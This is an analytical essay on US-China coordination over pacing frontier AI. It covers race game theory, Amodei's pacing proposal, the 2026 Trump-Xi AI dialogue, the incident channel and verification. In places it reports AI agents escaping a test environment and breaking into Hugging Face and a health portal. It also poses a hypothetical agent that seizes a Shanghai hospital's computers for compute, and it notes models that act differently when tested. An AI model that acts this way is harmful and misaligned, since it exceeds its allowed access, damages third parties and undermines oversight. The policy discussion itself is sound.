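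In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described competition between companies, which has the same structure as competition between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face break-in that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to adapt. Antitrust law and ordinary regulation can resolve the dilemma among companies, but no higher authority can resolve it between the US and Chinese governments.

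On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the industry's most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

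Amodei described four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* But he only partly supports a level playing field. He also wants tighter restrictions on chips and distillation so that the United States keeps its lead, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. Equal rules would leave that lead as it is. Amodei would like China to accept rules while the United States works to hold it back, and it is harder to persuade Beijing to accept that than equal rules.

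Altman said he agreed with Amodei about pacing. On 23 September the two men briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The United States and China both hold vetoes on the Council, so it cannot impose a limit on either.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show when the reply holds. Two countries each decide whether to race or show restraint. Advanced AI is worth 10 points, which they share equally unless one races alone and takes them all. Only racing creates a chance of catastrophe, in which each country would lose 100 points no matter who caused it.

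In the first case, the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent if one country races and 4 per cent if both do. The lone racer expects 10 points minus 2 per cent of 100, which is 8. Its rival gets none of the prize but bears the same risk, so it expects −2. If both race, each expects 5 − 4 = 1. The last column repeats the calculation with chances of 6 and 10 per cent.

| What the countries do | Lower risk (2% and 4%) | Higher risk (6% and 10%) |
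| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain themselves | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 8 for the racer, −2 for its rival | 4 for the racer, −6 for its rival |
| Both race | 1 each | −5 each |

At the lower risk, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of −2 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 although they could have had 5. Johnson is right about a rule that China ignores, which would take the United States from 1 to −2, but a rule that both countries kept would raise it to 5.

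At the higher risk, each country does best by doing what the other does. If the other side holds back, a country earns 5 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If the other side races, it earns −5 by racing and −6 by holding back. Neither country gains by cheating, but each government has to believe that the other will hold back. Going first can even make sense here. If the United States visibly restrained itself, China would do better to follow than to race, provided that Chinese leaders saw the risk as equally high.

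A country that races instead of holding back always gains 5 points of the prize but loses 1 point for each percentage point of risk it adds, so racing benefits it only if it adds less than five percentage points. In the higher-risk case, the first racer adds six percentage points and the second adds four, so a country would lose by starting a race but gain by joining one. If the second racer also added more than five, neither country would race.

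At the lower risk, an agreement needs a way to detect cheating. If a country that detects cheating starts to race as well, both end up with 1. The threat to do so is credible because the victim prefers 1 to −2. If *q* is the chance of detection, a cheat expects 8(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 8 − 7*q*. Honest restraint is worth 5, so cheating has no advantage once *q* reaches 3/7, about 43 per cent, and the agreement would hold even if inspectors missed more than half of all violations.

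That is encouraging, but the figure depends on how early cheating is detected. If detection comes late and the cheat keeps enough of a head start to finish with 3 points instead of 1, the required chance of detection rises to 60 per cent. If the cheat would still finish with more than 5 points, even certain detection would not deter it.

The example assumes that the two countries are equally strong, choose only once, and earn nothing along the way. It also assumes that they agree about the size of the risk, but real governments may not. If Washington believes the lower figures and Beijing believes the higher ones, Washington will race regardless, and Beijing's best response is then to race too. The same would happen if their beliefs were reversed.

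The example also assumes that governments care about how well they do, and not just about beating each other. A government that looks only at the difference between the two scores sees no benefit in restraint. The difference is zero whether both hold back or both race, since a catastrophe hurts them equally. Racing alone puts a country 10 points ahead. So even if an agreement wouldn't weaken the United States relative to China, US leaders would see a benefit in it only if they also cared about avoiding the catastrophe.

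### What formal models add

Researchers have studied fuller versions of this game for about a decade. In an early one, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modeled competing developers who could give up safety for speed. In their model, disaster was more likely when competitors knew a lot about one another's progress. Inspections could therefore add to the risk, because they could reveal how close a rival is as well as whether it is cheating. Other researchers have argued that the problem is one of trust, as in the higher-risk column above, and not a prisoner's dilemma.

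In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for either possibility and for unequal countries. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that hits both. They chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *C* is the harm from the catastrophe on the same scale, and can be greater than 1.

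If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *P* is the state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

In a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), a joint pause between two evenly matched states is stable if both think a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. To pause while its rival kept racing, a state would need to put that ratio much higher, at about 8.9.

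A lead changes this a good deal. Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both sides made the same choice. The frontrunner then pauses once *C* reaches about 1, even if the laggard races, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.7, even if the frontrunner has paused. Between those values, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, which is the outcome Johnson fears and which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

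Agreement is easier when the winner gains less. With *W* at 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold for evenly matched states falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, so it matters whether politicians are right that the winner takes everything. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal lead in frontier models would turn into military domination. Military domination also depends on factories, energy and logistics, and a country with slightly better models might not be ahead in any of them.

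The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which advocates the moratorium the paper defends. In the model, a joint pause still ends with one state building superintelligence safely, so the results support pacing more than a permanent ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government initiatives of 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes now.

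### Unequal starting positions

The same rules can affect a leader and a follower quite differently. If both governments capped AI at the level of today's best American model, American developers would have to stop at once, while Chinese developers could continue for about seven months, until they reached the cap and erased the American lead. If both countries instead paused development where they were, China would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. Washington would presumably prefer the pause and Beijing the cap, so a promise to accept "the same rules" leaves open the hardest question, which is which of the two to adopt.

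A testing standard is closer to neutral than a limit, because it can delay each new model by the same number of days. Standards are therefore easier to defend against Johnson's objection.

Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, objects in The New Indian Express that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Applying the Roussel model, he concludes that the laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. The model's formulas partly support him, since the wider the gap, the worse the laggard must think a catastrophe would be before it agrees to pause. But by the same formulas, a wider gap also makes a sprint by the laggard less likely to succeed, which is why export controls appeal to the leader.

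Amodei's language about China could be another obstacle. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it a "grave danger". The writer cited research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but conceded that the research was about the public, not political leaders.

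### Cheating

Many sceptics think China would sign an agreement and then ignore it. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacked the "Pacing the Frontier" statement on this ground, warning that a pact nobody can verify "slows down exactly one country: ours". The article compared such a pact to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised early cuts in emissions while China promised only to stop increasing them by about 2030.

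The Paris agreement comparison weakens the level-playing-field argument less than it seems to, because Paris let each country choose its own target, whereas the argument calls for the same obligation on the United States and China. Paris is a good reason to refuse unequal terms. The point about verification is more serious, and people who favour a slowdown share it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

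Jeremie Harris expects a deadly accident to push Trump and Xi into emergency talks. He co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he said that today's technology could not confidently show whether China had stopped. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, disagree. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) rejects the claim that the United States has no choice but to race because it could not check on China.

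In the worked example a 43 per cent chance of detection was enough, but the chance would probably differ between the two countries. American companies have employees who resign in public, journalists who investigate them and shareholders who sue, so a secret American training run would quite likely come out even without inspectors. Chinese developers work under much tighter control of information, so an agreement that relied on leaks would restrain the United States more. The sceptics therefore have a good argument against weak verification, though not against every agreement.

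### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between two countries does not bind a third. In the worked example, if a third country raced alone, the two that held back would each get −2 instead of 5. More competitors should also make a stable pause harder to reach, as Roussel and colleagues expect based on the earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

For now, other countries lack the hardware to compete at the frontier. Even the European Union holds only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so the United States and China could limit frontier development by themselves for a while. The risk that others catch up grows with time, since chips improve and a long pause gives other countries a reason to invest. A lasting limit would therefore need more members, but countries that want to develop frontier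 AI would see it as a way to keep them out. Sinha makes this complaint on India's behalf, arguing that measures that slow China also slow everyone else.

### Domestic rules that wait for a treaty

The reply to Johnson is risky because, if American rules are fair only when China accepts them too, opponents can say that Congress should wait for Beijing. China could then block American AI safety rules by refusing to agree, and any president could block them by declining to negotiate. The senators rejected such waiting in their letter to Trump.

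ChinaTalk also concludes that the United States could regulate AI by itself without losing its lead, though limits on compute would reduce that lead. It cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover about half of this by distilling American models. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might not change much.

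These estimates are rough, and they would be too optimistic if Chinese developers learned mainly from stolen secrets or published research, since delaying a release doesn't cut off either source. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion by considering only compute. It argues that a tenfold American advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and that the cost of safety rules is too small to matter against that lead. This argument is persuasive for audits and incident reports, but it would not apply to a long halt to training.

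American companies already accept some delays that their Chinese rivals do not. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

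A single 90-day delay would use up less than half of a seven-month lead. But the waiting period would apply to every generation of models, so the lead would keep shrinking unless China slowed down as well. Congress could address this by applying testing and reporting rules immediately and making any lasting limit conditional on a matching Chinese one. Someone would then have to certify that China had complied, which most American laws of this kind leave to the president.

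## The 2026 dialogue and the incident channel

In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and both governments have put these in writing. The two measures fall far short of an agreement in which each country shows restraint only if it has proof that the other is doing the same. US officials have told journalists that the two men also reached an understanding about military AI in November, but there is no other evidence of it.

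### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI, and South China Morning Post (2026) reported that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing it. Washington seemed less eager to publicize the dialogue. Two days earlier, the White House had published a fact sheet on the visit's results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). A long agency summary of it, Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. The summary may have left out the AI dialogue, though that would be an odd omission. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*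 considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

On 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit to Washington began, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for what was officially a round of trade talks. China Daily's Xinhua report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end. But according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

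AI safety reached the two presidents through the officials who negotiate tariffs. This is practical because Bessent and He already meet often and their presidents listen to them. But either government could treat the channel as one more thing to bargain over, and neither man runs an organisation that tests AI models.

The Washington summit of 23–25 September produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS that the new working groups could still help stop disputes from escalating.

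### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) includes its AI passages. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), dated 26 September.

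| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such item; "AI" throughout |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
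| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Xi may have agreed to say "super intelligence", but his foreign ministry did not use the term in its own list. The administration's term has the same legal scope as "artificial intelligence", so the two names should cover the same systems. But the White House applied its term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them, so officials might have to argue over whether a faulty trading program, for example, counts as an SI incident.

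The dates also differ slightly. An October session would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, while one in early November would probably have satisfied both. The two governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, so they presumably count the New York talks as the first.

The lists match in substance, and both commit the governments to little. Neither government defined an incident, named an office to run the channel, set a deadline for notifying the other side or promised to keep the channel open during a dispute. The dialogue is for exchanging views, so it belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder, and the channel is one rung up. Neither list requires companies to test or delay a model.

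The Chinese ministry separately recorded a related promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum concerns encounters between armed forces, and the ministry did not connect it to AI.

Each government publicly described the result to suit its existing policy. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

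### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology.

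That goes beyond the September texts. Comparing test methods would be a step towards common standards, although each delegation could take part and change nothing at home. Bessent was describing his own expectations, and he warned his audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Bessent also made it clear that the work was unfinished. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reports him saying that the governments "are establishing" the incident channel. More than six weeks earlier, the White House had described the dialogue as established.

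The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese Communist Party newspaper. Trump named AI, farm products and energy as areas for wider cooperation, according to *Доналд Тръмп*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could in principle cover AI.

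It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The reports of the Shenzhen meeting describe one conversation between the leaders, in which AI came up along with trade, Taiwan and drug enforcement, and do not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue. Technical officials may have met elsewhere without an announcement, the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or they may have missed the date.

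The officials at the meeting could approve a dialogue, but the guest list makes a technical session, such as one comparing ways to test models, unlikely. According to UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, a report from Taiwan, Trump brought Rubio, Bessent, Greer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the White House aides Stephen Miller and Dan Scavino, and the ambassador to China, David Perdue. Xi brought He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his deputy Ma Zhaoxu, Finance Minister Lan Fo'an, the head of the state planning commission, Zheng Shanjie, and three senior party officials.

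The next occasion is the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says the meeting will be in mid-December and is expected to cover tariff cuts and the future of the two countries' tariff truce. The report mentions no plans to discuss AI there.

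### What only US officials have described

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the military use of AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA. The Chinese report of the meeting contains Xi's general remark about human control but nothing about weapons. The leaders could have put the agreement in writing, since they and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration on peace the same day.

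Bessent's descriptions of the understanding do not quite match. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing a single target. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement. Under this narrower version, a general could order an attack and leave every later decision to machines.

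"Involved" is vague as well. It could mean that a person must approve each strike after seeing the evidence, or only that a person watches a screen and has a few seconds to object.

The difference matters because both militaries want AI for its speed. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The narrow version of the understanding would probably not restrict that command, but the broad version could stop it from using weapons that select their own targets.

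Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's army also hopes to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. He agreed with the aim of the understanding, arguing that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Without these, it is hard to know where a human check would help most.

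Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It covers more kinds of weapon than the 2024 Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but the Lima statement at least had an agreed wording. Outsiders would have a much better reason to believe in the Shenzhen understanding if China's government published it in its own words.

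Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. Frudd reports that Trump told reporters at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some, but quotes only those two words. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The day before, he had told NBC that both men favoured at least minimal limits. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong reporter 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

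An undefined limit does not yet restrict anything. Trump's remarks are still of some interest because he opposes global rules, yet he said on American television that he and Xi both wanted rules of some kind. If Xi shares that view, their officials have permission to try to agree on a text.

### How an incident channel would work

Newspapers have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That line connected two leaders for rare and obvious emergencies. An AI channel would usually have to deal with events that start small, that a private company may have caused, and that no one understands yet. It would probably look more like a duty desk with technical staff.

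Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A government cannot warn another about an incident it does not know about. None of the American reporting bills had become law by the end of November.

The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm.

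Under an access rule, officials could send a warning while the agent is still only looking around, but they would also report many break-ins that cause no harm. If there were too many of these messages, the other side might stop reading them carefully. Under a harm rule, officials would send fewer messages, but too late to prevent the harm. The governments could use both rules, with a routine notice for access and an urgent call for damage.

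Triolo suggests that technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. CAISI is an obvious American candidate, though it currently tests models rather than handling urgent incident calls. China would have to choose among several ministries and research institutes.

Officials must also decide which incidents are urgent enough to bring to a president. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly if either kind affects the systems that control nuclear weapons or infrastructure of similar importance.

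The channel is much better suited to accidents than to attacks. A government that had ordered an attack would not report it, and might use the channel to pass it off as an accident. Attacks by criminals fall in between, because both governments would usually want to stop them but might suspect each other of protecting the criminals.

### A hospital in Shanghai

Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an AI agent, and a mistake in the test set-up gives it access to the internet. On Monday it enters the network of a Shanghai hospital in search of computing power. On Wednesday it overwrites a database. The hospital can no longer look up patients' medicines and ambulances have to go elsewhere, although no one in the United States intended the intrusion or the harm.

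A company may not notice that its own agents have attacked someone. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If an attack on a Chinese target took as long to identify, Chinese investigators would have several days to trace it to American servers before anyone in Washington could explain it.

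Once the company knows about an incident, it has reasons to delay telling the government. Its lawyers will worry about lawsuits, and its engineers will want to be sure first. Even Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give it 15 days to report.

Even if the company calls within an hour, the timing of a warning depends on the reporting threshold. If the threshold is unauthorised access, an official could warn Beijing on Monday, in time for the hospital to disconnect its database. If the threshold is serious harm, officials would have nothing to report until Wednesday. They would also need to know that the network belongs to a hospital in China, which may not be clear from an internet address.

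A useful message would identify the affected network, describe what the agent did and explain how to stop it. American officials would be most reluctant to share this information, because an account of how the agent got in would also show how to get into similar hospitals, including American ones, and the agent's logs could reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry left that subject out of their September lists.

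Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the message. Some invented numbers show why its contents matter. Suppose Chinese officials start with a 30 per cent suspicion that the attack was deliberate. They expect Washington to report an accident 80 per cent of the time if it really was one, and to claim an accident 60 per cent of the time if it was not. After a bare message, their suspicion is

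(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 24 per cent

The message alone hardly reduces suspicion, because a guilty government would probably send it too. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as detailed logs and a command that shuts the agent down, would make it more convincing. If a guilty government could produce a message with such evidence only 10 per cent of the time, the probability that the sender is guilty would fall to about 5 per cent.

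But the more convincing the messages are, the more suspicious Beijing becomes when none arrives. With the same figures, silence raises its suspicion from 30 to 46 per cent if it expected a bare message, and to 66 per cent if it expected one with good evidence. Washington might be silent only because the company had told it nothing. So an incident channel without fast domestic reporting could leave Beijing more suspicious than no channel at all, at least if Chinese officials overestimated how much Washington knew.

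Chinese staff would also have to acknowledge the message, pass the instructions to the hospital and persuade their superiors to hold off on retaliation while they checked the evidence. They might not be allowed to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The reverse case is harder in some respects. If an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model disabled a hospital in Chicago, the Chinese developer would have no logs of the agent's actions, and the person running it might be in a third country. Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing, but American officials might not believe it.

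Bessent's view of Chinese models could add to that problem. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. That is hard to reconcile with the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal, though he may have meant only deliberate attacks. If American officials expect warnings to come mainly from China, they may neglect the reporting system Washington needs to send its own warnings.

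### The maritime precedent

The United States and China have nearly three decades of experience with talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which they signed in 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation between their ships and aircraft. Delegations met under the agreement in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. The delegations reviewed how well each side had followed the agreed rules for encounters and chose topics for 2027, according to a Global Times (2026) story on the military talks.

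The meeting included the kind of people the AI dialogue seems to lack so far. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which cites the South China Morning Post, the American delegation came from the Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, the Air Force, the Coast Guard and the Pentagon, and described the meeting as a discussion between operators.

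The agreement's record is mixed. It did not prevent a collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane in April 2001, in which the Chinese pilot died. China halted the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, and the two sides have met twice a year since.

The two militaries went without these talks for 20 months, starting when an accident near Taiwan would have been most dangerous. Beijing evidently saw the talks as something it could withhold to show displeasure. Either government could do the same with an AI channel. If a rogue AI agent disabled a Shanghai hospital during a crisis over Taiwan, it would look much more like an act of war than the same accident in a quiet month.

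One partial remedy is to separate the incident channel from the dialogue. Ministers could then suspend their meetings to make a political point while duty staff kept answering messages. The two governments would have to agree to this in advance, and either could still break the agreement, but a government that values the warnings it receives would have some reason to keep it.

Officials in the maritime talks also have advantages that AI officials would lack. A navy knows where its own ships are and can order their captains to change course. The US government does not know what every American company's AI agents are doing, and it may learn about an incident from news reports. The two militaries also share written rules for encounters, so their officers can discuss whether a pilot broke one, but the two countries have no common rules for AI agents.

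The two militaries also have a working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It could eventually handle accidents involving military AI, but probably not those involving a software company's AI agent.

### What specialists expect of the talks

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of cooperating. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

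James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable model for AI. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control needs, and he thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. These are objections to negotiating limits now, but they apply much less to an incident channel, which might supply some of the missing data.

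Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, wants technical exchanges that do not require either side to accept a binding restraint. His suggested subjects include how to test for loss of control, what to do about models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build closed test environments that actually contain an agent, which would have helped OpenAI in July. Each country gains if the other's agents stay in their test environments, so containment methods are probably the easiest safety knowledge to justify sharing with a rival. However, the details of a containment system may also help someone defeat it.

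Chan proposes starting with even less. Under his "selective sharing" approach, the two sides would first exchange limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, and leave detailed disclosure rules for later. Officials would learn little new from the public reports themselves, but exchanging them would show who answers at the other end, how long a translation takes and which questions the other side refuses to discuss, all of which are better learned before an emergency.

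Chan also stressed that an official dialogue gives Chinese experts a "green light from the top" to take part, which private meetings between researchers cannot provide. That is a good reason to value such a dialogue even if its first sessions achieve little.

Sheehan suggested that a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents would be meaningful results for the November round. Chan considered both feasible. Bessent described work on both in November, but neither government appears to have published a schedule of sessions, a contact point or a definition of an incident by early December.

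## Why the White House resists limits

Trump could agree to a dialogue and an incident channel without slowing down any American company. Since its first weeks in office, his administration has opposed international agreements that go further. Officials have given several reasons for this position. Some are much better supported than others, and a few apply only to certain kinds of agreement.

### The record from Paris to Shenzhen

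At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement in favour of open, safe and trustworthy AI. The statement was not binding and set no limit on development, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI was not going "to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that when large companies ask for safety rules, those rules may protect the companies more than the public.

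That July Trump presented his AI Action Plan in Washington and signed three executive orders. In his speech, he promised to "reassert the future, which belongs to America" (Hendrix 2025, *Transcript*). In the plan, officials complained that international bodies had favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some standards. They wanted American diplomats to resist both. They also wanted CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, so they did not object to safety testing as long as Americans ran it.

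Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took the same position at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He told the members, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." A day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, but he gave no details. The two speeches are consistent if the administration objects to foreign supervision of American AI but not to international verification in general.

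A year later, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, Trump's public position was much the same. He wrote on 14 September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as The Straits Times reported. On 24 September, the day of his White House talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Five days later, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, although the White House had just announced a dialogue on the subject.

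Trump made his broadest statement at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told the other leaders, as quoted in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He presumably meant rules that would hold companies back, because he also said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. Taken literally, his statement would also cover the safety audits he had endorsed in September.

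### Staying ahead

Officials most often cite the race with China. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has coordinated AI policy since October, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He believes that falling behind would expose the country to more danger from its adversaries, and that a country in the lead can better deal with the dangers. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026).

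This is a good reason not to stop alone while China continues, but a weaker reason to refuse an agreement, because a rule that delays both countries equally leaves the United States ahead.

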